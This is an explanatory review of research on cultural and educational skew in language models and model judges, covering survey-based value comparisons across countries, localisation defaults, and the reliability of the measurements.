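# Cultural and Educational Bias in Safety-Aligned Language Models and in Their Judgements

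## What is a cultural or educational skew in a language model?

Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China treat convenience stores as a source of fresh, reliable prepared meals. Two people, one from each country, who see a picture of a boxed lunch on a convenience-store shelf will probably agree about what it is but disagree about whether it would make a good dinner, and neither will be wrong. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to introduce a benchmark for AI systems that rate images. Such a system has to give the lunch a score, and unless that score falls exactly halfway between the two countries' views, it will be closer to one than to the other.

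A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It has a cultural skew when its output is systematically closer to the beliefs, habits or standards of some cultures than to those of others. It has an educational skew when its output is systematically closer to those of highly educated people. A skew is not necessarily an error, as the lunch example shows. Skews matter more as people use models for work that used to need human judgement, such as marking essays, moderating posts and grading other models' answers.

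### How a model comes to give verdicts

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and it absorbs grammar, facts and attitudes in roughly the proportions found there. In post-training, it learns how to behave from example answers, preferences and rewards. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) names two of the usual techniques: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters preferred. An aligned model is one that has been post-trained to be helpful and avoid harm.

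People cannot read every answer a model gives during training, so developers often train a reward model on a sample of human preferences and use its scores in place of human ratings. The people who supplied the sample therefore have a disproportionate influence on the finished language model.

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, images or other models' answers. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, count reward models among the judges, and write the procedure as

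E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the thing under judgement, C is the context (mostly the instructions), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model and E is the evaluation it generates. E can be a score, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice between two texts. The formula shows where culture can get in. An instruction to rate how helpful an answer is leaves open what counts as help, and to whom. Whatever C leaves open, P has to supply.

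A jury combines the scores or votes of several model judges into one verdict, in the hope that their errors will partly cancel. One proposal is to choose the judges by developer origin, the country or region where each model's developer is based. To check a judge or a jury, researchers compare its verdicts with those of a group of human raters, called the reference pool. The same judge of boxed lunches could agree with an American pool and a Chinese pool to very different degrees.

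### WEIRD populations and the cultural map

Much of the research describes the skew with a term from psychology, WEIRD, which stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic and labels the populations that psychologists have mostly studied. Dhingra cites work which finds that the values in language models have converged on those of WEIRD societies. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026), a review of one computing research community's papers, calls the label political rather than neutral, and notes that membership is never settled because countries' wealth and democratic governance change. The label also combines five properties, so a model whose answers match those of WEIRD respondents may be matching the views of Westerners, the rich or graduates, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

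Researchers usually measure a skew in values against the World Values Survey, a series of interviews, conducted in waves since the early 1980s, with people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people can plan their lives free of obligations to kin. In a factor analysis (a method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers) of ten indicators, these two axes accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries.

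Each country is a point on the map, and researchers can plot a model the same way by asking it the same questions. As populations grow richer, more educated and longer-lived, they tend to move from the lower left to the upper right. The World Values Survey describes this as an "emancipatory moral progression", but nothing in the factor analysis supports that praise. A model's position in the upper right does not establish whether its values are good.

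### Four things that go by the name of cultural bias

Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, read 378 papers on culture and language technology and found nine different "cultural capabilities", from translation to the prediction of survey answers. They warn that improving one does not automatically improve another. The most important distinctions for understanding skew are between what a model knows about a culture, which culture it assumes when nobody names one, what values it states, and what standards it applies when it judges.

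The simplest kind of skew is a gap in knowledge. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) summarises CulturalBench, a test with 1,696 questions about 45 regions. On its hard version, the models of the time scored below 62 percent, while humans scored 92 percent. Questions like these name the country, so the model doesn't have to guess which culture is meant. It also doesn't have to give an opinion or grade anything. Wrong answers come mostly from missing knowledge, although the test's makers also blame a tendency to settle on the stereotype when several answers are correct.

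A model can know about a user's culture and still assume a different one when it answers. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan, which is right for most Japanese pumpkins. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. Naming the country helps, as does cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture, but most people who type a question in Japanese do not think to add that they live in Japan.

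*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) measured this default in 32 models by asking 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, in 12 languages without naming a country. Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 percent of responses. Coincidence alone would have produced 26 percent, since some countries share answers with the United States (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21). The default is weaker than the 50 percent figure suggests, because many responses listed several countries. In 17.5 percent of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one, while in 6.5 percent the American answer replaced the local one. The excess over coincidence varied widely between models, from almost none in Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points in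 Grok 4.

Customs show the same pattern as facts. At a birthday party in Indonesia, for example, the host sets a wrapped present aside to open later. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 scenarios about such customs from profiles of 75 countries and asked three open models for advice. When no country was named, the advice matched the documented custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country, as one would expect if the models already defaulted to an American setting.

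Even when the country was named, the models picked the right custom from two options in 76 to 87 percent of cases but produced it in open-ended advice in only 58 to 75 percent. Part of the difficulty is that a model can know a custom without recognizing when it is relevant. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives the example of a request for sunscreen advice, where expectations about clothing may apply though the user never mentions them.

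Unlike facts, values supply principles for evaluating, justifying and guiding behaviour, according to *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026). Someone can describe a norm accurately and decline to follow it. In one case in *Whose Norms?* (2026), 80 percent of people chose the culturally expected option when asked for the norm, but only 20 percent chose it when asked for their own preference. The models in that study applied norms more rigidly than people did. For instance, they treated public courtesy as binding where people allowed themselves to put comfort first. Ignorance of the norm cannot explain this difference, since the models applied it. The difference is not obviously a Western lean either. A model's stated values can depart from a population's in any direction.

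Finally, a skew can lie in the standards a model applies when it judges. Bhandari describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models scored interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The Indian candidates received lower scores, which the researchers traced to features of language such as varied vocabulary and complex sentences. Swapping names to signal a different caste or religion did not by itself produce a bias. A model could answer factual questions about India correctly, express equal respect for every applicant, and still return the same scores. Lower scores do not prove unfairness on their own, since the candidates might have differed in other ways, but they are a reason to examine what a model rewards when it judges, which its answers to survey questions may not reveal.

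### Two senses of educational skew

The interview study also bears on education, a word that covers two separate skews in this literature.

A model may agree with the opinions of highly educated people. To test this, researchers compare its answers to survey questions with those of respondents grouped by schooling. If graduates and people who left school at sixteen differ over immigration, for example, researchers check which group's answers are closer to the model's. The model only picks an option from a list, so its writing style doesn't affect the result.

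A model may also treat one style taught in school as the standard for quality. A judge that rewards complex sentences and a wide vocabulary does this, whatever answers it would give to questions about immigration. A judge of lesson transcripts would show a similar skew if it always preferred a teacher who draws out the answer with questions to one who demonstrates and has the class repeat, regardless of what the pupils learned.

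A model's own views can be skewed without its judgements being skewed, and vice versa. For example, a model with political views typical of graduates could still give full marks to a blunt, well-argued essay that rejects those views, and a model with no detectable politics could mark down every essay written in short sentences. The effects of schooling and culture are harder to separate, because schools in different countries teach different ways of building an argument. A preference for one of these ways is both educational and cultural. British and Indian applicants may well have differed in both schooling and culture, so we cannot tell from a gap in their scores how much is due to each.

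### Country, language and culture

Researchers cannot measure a culture directly, so they use a proxy. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 72.8 percent of papers used language as the main proxy, 22.2 percent used a country or region, and 5 percent used something else. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), by contrast, calls country borders the most popular boundary. The two may disagree partly because Chakraborty and colleagues' larger survey includes many papers on translation and dialect, where language is the natural unit.

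The proxies are not interchangeable. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries, including Switzerland, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These countries do not all have the same tax year. A model that answers "911" to a question in Spanish about the emergency number is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain. Switching language also does not represent all its speakers equally. When asked in French, the models over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Congo and Mali. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras and Bolivia. A test that uses French to stand for "French-speaking culture" will mostly measure how well the model serves France.

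Country is no better a proxy for culture, since people within a country differ by region, religion, class and age. Arif and colleagues therefore treat their country profiles as descriptions of common preferences, not as truths about everyone who lives there. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) looked at 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that about 37 percent listed an overly narrow or coarse proxy among their own limitations. It is hard to see how they could have avoided using one, but it becomes a problem when a result about a proxy is presented as a claim about a culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing only something narrow, such as answers to a questionnaire on national values or a set of trivia.

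### How loosely papers define the bias

According to *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), most research in the field defines culture only at a high level, so the choice of dataset determines the definition by default. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) similarly argues that researchers usually assume their definitions and proxies are relevant and seldom justify them.

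"Bias" is also often poorly defined. Bhandari reviewed 20 papers on cultural bias from 2025 and judged that a quarter gave no concrete definition of it. Only 45 percent clearly explained why the behaviour they measured was wrong. Sixty percent identified the people directly affected vaguely or not at all, and 35 percent gave specific examples of possible harm. The review is a small course project by one author, who stopped adding papers once there seemed to be enough, and each paper moves the percentages by five points. The coding may also be too lenient. Bhandari's main example of a concrete definition, a passage from the interview study, states which scores the researchers compared but not what would make a difference between them a bias. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though the general complaint is consistent with the larger surveys.

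Two papers from 2026 show why the definition of cultural bias matters. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a tendency to favour entities associated with the West, such as names or foods. Their ideal model prefers the locally appropriate entity when the text contains a cultural cue and stays neutral when it does not. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren and Cook (2026) treat it as misalignment with a target population, measured as the distance from that population's survey answers. If a model learned to choose the right dish for a dinner in Cairo but remained as far as before from Egyptian opinion on divorce, its bias would have shrunk under the first definition and stayed the same under the second.

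## Whose values do aligned models express in surveys?

Researchers ask a model survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, most often in the World Values Survey. They then compare the model's answers with the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, and rank the countries by how close they are to the model. The United States, Canada, Australia and northern Europe are usually among the closest, and countries in Africa and the Middle East among the furthest. How much the ranking means depends partly on how researchers calculate the distance.

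### From a questionnaire to a distance

A country gives a spread of answers, whereas a model gives one answer each time. Researchers have three ways to get a spread from a model. They can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages outright. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ask for percentages, because earlier work had found these more accurate than the alternatives. They score the match between a model M and a country c as

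A(M, c) = average over all questions of [1 − WD(D_M, D_c) / (N − 1)]

where D_M and D_c are the two spreads of answers, N is the number of options and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one spread into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a country splits evenly between the first two. If the model puts everything on "strongly agree", half of its weight has to move by one step. The distance is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. If the model puts everything on "strongly disagree", the score is about 0.17. Real scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so a difference of a tenth between two countries is large.

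The Jensen-Shannon distance, another common measure, ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "strongly agree", a model that answers "agree" scores as badly as one that answers "strongly disagree".

Comparing a model with a country on the cultural map takes only ten indicators. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), these are happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, post-materialism (roughly, ranking freedom and participation above economic and physical security) and an index of personal autonomy. The measure is the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's. The result is easy to picture but rests on very few questions, and a country missing even one item is excluded. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural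 Alignment* (2026) could place only 88 countries, where an earlier study had placed 107. Models' answers also change with the wording of the prompt, so many studies average over several versions.

### The nearest countries

One of the first large comparisons came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) put 2,556 questions to one of its models, 353 of them from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. Anthropic had trained the model on feedback mostly from North Americans, but also on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The model's answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and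 South American countries.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that a GPT model's survey answers match a nation's less closely the more culturally distant that nation is from the United States. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from one of OpenAI's GPT models and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The United States and Uruguay were nearest to the model, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and the model's match with the nation was −0.70.

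Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that doesn't ask for opinions. When asked which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together, people in WEIRD societies tend to pick hair and beard, which fall into the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which is used to wash it. Across 20 such triads, the model's choices most resembled those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

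Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on the cultural map among 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for all but the oldest, averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-4 was closest to New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to Sweden. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. They differed in how secular they were, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. The nearest countries also vary between studies. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that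 answered as a "typical person" fell among the Catholic countries of Europe.

Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight models, 144 questions and 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest for the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89) and lowest for Myanmar and Egypt (both 0.79). China was among its six worst matches. However, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Chinese models favour harmony, while Western ones favour autonomy.

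Slovakia and Mongolia came third and fourth in DeepSeek-R1's ranking, which is hard to explain by the amount of Slovak and Mongolian text on the internet. Some countries' opinions are close to the world average, so any model with middling answers will match them well. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the countries and scored that average against each country. This is a harder test than a ranking, where some country has to come first even if the model represents none of them well. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and matched some developed countries better. The average was the better match for most countries, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia as well as Egypt and Libya, and would have represented most people in the survey better than the model did.

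### Naming the country or changing the language

Naming a country in the prompt can reduce the skew in a model's default answers, but it does not always do so. Tao and colleagues found that this cultural prompting cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71 percent of countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

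Durmus and colleagues showed that naming a country in a prompt can make a model exaggerate that country's views. About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The Anthropic model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

The evidence on language is mixed. When Durmus and colleagues translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not become more like those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues tested ten countries in eight languages and found that using the local language improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 combinations of model, country and prompt. The gains were small. The average score across the eight models rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for China and from 0.84 to 0.86 for Germany.

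Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models and found almost no benefit from language alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.012 closer to the language's speakers and the other three models slightly further away. The study may disagree with Liu and colleagues' because Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which invites a description of a population, while Wedgwood and colleagues recorded a single answer. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found no detectable link between a model's lean on political topics in a language and the survey values of that language's speakers, but with only 16 languages the test could easily have missed one.

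Wedgwood and colleagues also compared three ways of naming a country. They told the model where the user was from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. GPT-5.4's answers started about 0.34 from the human ones, and the three prompts reduced that distance by 0.007, 0.031 and 0.073 respectively. Some of the distance was unavoidable, because one answer cannot match a divided population. Asking for a prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 all three prompts had about the same small effect. Answers about religion and gender roles improved most, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

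### What models expect other people to value

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested how accurately models predict people's moral values. It drew on data from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who had used a one-to-five scale to rate statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, and ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro. The results therefore concern the models' predictions about other people, which may differ from the values the models express as their own.

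The models overestimated overall moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Westernised ones. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The use of English did not cause this pattern. According to Dolan, the researchers got the same result when they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. A different theory of morality, tested on data from 63 countries, gave the same pattern. The main sample came from the internet, so it probably overrepresents educated and globally connected people. Answering habits may also contribute, since people who tend to agree with any statement will appear more morally concerned on a five-point scale.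 Despite these problems with the survey data, the models' estimates are not safe to use in place of a survey. A user who names Nigeria in a prompt may get a mistaken idea of Nigerians instead of the American default.

### How a model rearranges the distances between countries

The studies so far compare a model with one country at a time. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked whether countries that differ in surveys still differ when a model answers in their languages. They used 13 questions about whether an action, such as divorce or taking a bribe, is ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times in every language that the survey interviewers had used. The researchers averaged the answers, weighted by language, to get one set of scores for each country. They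 then calculated the distance between every pair of countries in the survey and in the model's answers, and subtracted one distance from the other.

In the model's answers, WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries moved closer together, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Some of this closeness comes from the method. Kenya's score is based mostly on answers in English, so it is bound to resemble Britain's, and Spain and Mexico share a single set of Spanish answers. But shared languages cannot explain the differences between topics.

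The convergence came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. On these, the model's answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries whichever language it used. Vicario and colleagues say at one point that the model was more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but this conflicts with their data, in which WEIRD populations are more accepting. Answers in the WEIRD range must therefore be more permissive than opinion in most other places.

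On bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere, including in WEIRD countries. On political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, its answers varied, and in many languages it gave a middling score. A Western lean could explain the answers on divorce and abortion, but not those on bribery or political violence. This pattern comes from only 13 questions and one small model from 2024, so it may not hold more widely, but it is a good reason to look at topics separately before giving a model a single place on a map.

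### Western or rich?

Several countries near the top of these rankings are not clearly "Western". Uruguay was as close as the United States to the model Atari and colleagues tested, and Chile came second for DeepSeek-R1. Atari and colleagues also found that a country's similarity to the model correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of its income per head, more strongly than with its cultural distance from the United States.

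Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tested the five parts of the WEIRD label separately. They gave 47 World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5 Instruct and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. For each country they recorded whether it counts as Western, the average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, income per head and a rating of political rights. Each measure alone was associated with a closer match between the model's answers and the country's. When all five were included in one regression, only income and being Western were still clearly associated with a closer match, and income had the larger coefficient (0.47 against 0.32).

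The evidence for income is stronger than the evidence against "Western". The p-value for being Western was 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, so a slightly different set of countries could have changed that result. The five measures are also correlated, so their effects are hard to separate with 64 countries. Schooling had no clear effect of its own, but a comparison between countries cannot show whether the model is closer to graduates than to other people in the same country.

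Qi and colleagues then grouped the countries by how well the model matched them on each question. Two groups matched better than the rest, with no significant difference between them. One contained the English-speaking countries and parts of western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained Russia and the main societies of East Asia. Qi and colleagues formed the groups from answers in which the model was playing a person from the country in question, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with China's place near the bottom for DeepSeek-R1. Similarly, GPT-5's match with China rose from 0.83 to 0.90 when Liu and colleagues told it to answer as a Chinese person. These models seem able to express East Asian opinion fairly well when a prompt asks for it, but these results don't show that they do so by default.

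Rich countries may have an advantage because they produce more of the text from which models learn. Developers rarely disclose where that text comes from, so Qi and colleagues used three indirect measures of a country's contribution: its number of internet users, the share of its population online, and a rating of internet freedom that covers access, censorship and users' rights. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third explains. If wealth helps only because it brings more training text, the link between a country's wealth and how closely the model matches its values should mostly disappear once the analysis accounts for the internet measures.

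Qi and colleagues left the number of internet users out of the analysis because it had no correlation with the match. The share of people online did not carry a significant part of the effect of wealth, but internet freedom did. Depending on the prompt, between 0.15 and 0.20 of the effect ran through internet freedom, while between 0.44 and 0.53 remained direct. This is weak support for the idea that the quantity of text is the cause, since the number of users ought to be the best substitute for quantity. Internet freedom may instead reflect whether people can write what they think or, as Qi and colleagues suggest, where developers recruit the people who rate answers in post-training. The well-matched group with Russia and East Asia did not have especially high internet freedom, so something else must explain its position.

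### Models released in 2026

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced.

| Study | Models tested | Newest model dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | One Anthropic model | 2023 or earlier |
| Atari and colleagues | A GPT model | 2023 or earlier |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 2023 |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 2024 |
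| Vicario and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 2024 |
| Liu and colleagues | Aya 23, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 |

The models in Zewail and colleagues' main test are also from 2024 or earlier. Qi and colleagues chose an old model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and put nearly all their probability on one option. That choice made the statistics easier, but it leaves open whether wealth predicts the match for models people use now.

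The few tests of models from 2026 suggest that the lean persists. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini for advice on ten personal dilemmas, with users from ten countries, and compared 840 responses with the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values of the user's country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, apparently because the models followed an old stereotype. The lean was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and reversed in those about authority at work. A language model scored the advice, so its own bias could have affected the figures.

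There is also evidence that recent models' answers differ greatly from those of every country, even the most similar ones. The early studies contain hints of this. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, Durmus and colleagues' model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Atari and colleagues' model was closest to WEIRD nations overall, but on some dimensions it fell outside the range of all 65 nations.

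*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a much larger scale. The study put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and scored both the models and about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from even their closest country. About 92 percent of the gap came from differences in average values, and the rest came from differences in spread. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the population of any country.

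Some of the distance may come from the set-up, because the models answered within 625 constructed scenarios, whereas the people had answered ordinary interview questions. Even so, the finding means that a statement such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland" shows which way the model leans, but not whether Finns would recognise its values as theirs.

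## How reliable are the survey measurements?

A study that places GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland assumes that this position is a property of the model. If so, asking the same questions in slightly different words should put the model in nearly the same place. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They put the ten questions behind the cultural map to 12 models and compared the answers with those of 88 countries. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained on Arabic text.

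### Noise against signal

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this variation by asking each question ten times with different seeds (the numbers that set the random choices). To measure the effect of wording, they wrote 30 introductions that told the model to answer as an ordinary person. Each combined one of ten descriptions, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The combative ones told the model to answer directly and decisively.

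For a model m and a question q, the noise-to-signal ratio is

NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q)

where each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread. σ_seed is the spread of the model's answers over the ten repeats, and σ_prompt is their spread over the 30 introductions. σ_culture is the spread between the different models' average answers to the question. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

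One question asks whether the respondent has signed a petition, might sign one or never would. GPT-4o-mini's answers had a spread of 0.52 across seeds (σ_seed) and 0.45 across prompts (σ_prompt), compared with a spread of 0.54 between models. The ratio of the model's own variation to the variation between models is (0.52 + 0.45) / 0.54, or about 1.8. On abortion, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so its ratio was 0.

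The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs, and above 2 for 14 of them. Larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for GPT-4o-mini under the same procedure. Claude's true ratios may be higher than reported, because Anthropic does not let users set the seed, so the calculation counts Claude's seed noise as zero.

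A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B, at the other extreme, moved by 0.11 units.

### What the ratio leaves out

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, which is an odd measure of culture. Suppose every model rates homosexuality at 9 or 10 on a scale where 10 means always justifiable, and people in some country average 3. The models' averages might differ by 0.4 points, and the noise in each model's answers might be 0.5. The ratio would be 1.25, so the question would fail the test. Yet the gap between the models and the country would be at least six points, or twelve times the noise. We could be confident that every model was more permissive than the country, even if we could not tell which model was the most permissive.

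A high ratio therefore undermines a ranking of models, but not evidence of a lean that they share. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any question with a ratio above 1 before linking a model to a culture. This is bad advice for measuring a shared lean, because it could remove the questions on which the models agree most.

Nguyen and Ahmad's method of combining the two kinds of noise also affects which pairs fail. They add the two together, but if the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller number. With that method, GPT-4o-mini's ratio for petitions would fall from 1.8 to 1.3, which is still a failure, but its ratio for national pride would fall from 1.18 to 0.86, which would pass. Nguyen and Ahmad call their sum conservative, but a higher estimate of the noise makes a pair more likely to fail.

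The denominator may also be too large, because some of the spread between models may have nothing to do with values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that included statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, but models that agreed with one tended to agree with both. This tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The study measured personality rather than culture, and the map's questions offer some protection against this bias, since a high number means devout on one of them and permissive on another. Even so, two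 models may be far apart on the map partly because one of them tends to choose higher numbers.

These problems affect the models' common lean less than their individual positions. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, with horizontal positions from 0.88 for Gemma2-2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further in that direction, so the neutral tone did not create the lean. The models were split on the other axis, with four of the ten on the traditional side. The ten results are not independent, since three of the models belong to one family and developers train on much of the same text. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, so their results can't show whether the lean would be as strong in Chinese or Arabic.

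### Are rankings of models worthless?

Rankings may be more reliable than the ratio suggests, at least at the top and bottom. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 short dilemmas based on the two axes of the map, each with two defensible courses of action. The model advised, acted on someone's behalf, chose for a person or judged what somebody else had done. Scores varied greatly with the role. Models picked the secular or emancipative (roughly, self-expression) option 57 percent of the time when acting for a user and 80 percent when judging another person's behaviour.

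The models' ranking changed less. Rankings agreed more than would be expected by chance across roles, topics, two languages and two randomness settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but some models in the middle of the table moved by nine places or more. T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th on the emancipative axis in one role and 4th in another.

Even the stable part of this ranking is open to doubt. Didenko and colleagues did not reword the prompts, and they always showed the two options in the same order. The option that counted towards the score came second in 91.5 percent of the dilemmas whose options they could classify. A model that chose the second option regardless of content would therefore have looked consistently emancipative and secular. They report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they kept no record of the effect's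 size. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found an order effect in all 18 of the model set-ups for which it had enough data. Some favoured the first option and others the second, by up to 16 percentage points.

### When a model refuses to answer

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models on the map, because a position requires all ten answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable rating of homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 introductions, and AceGPT-7B gave none for national pride.

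Scoring a refusal as zero variation is a mistake, because it makes a model that never answers look perfectly consistent. Excluding the model avoids this error, but the missing answers are not a random sample. Safety training teaches models to avoid subjects such as homosexuality, abortion and the nation, and attitudes to these subjects help to separate countries on the map. A study that excludes models that refuse therefore describes only those willing to give opinions on sensitive subjects.

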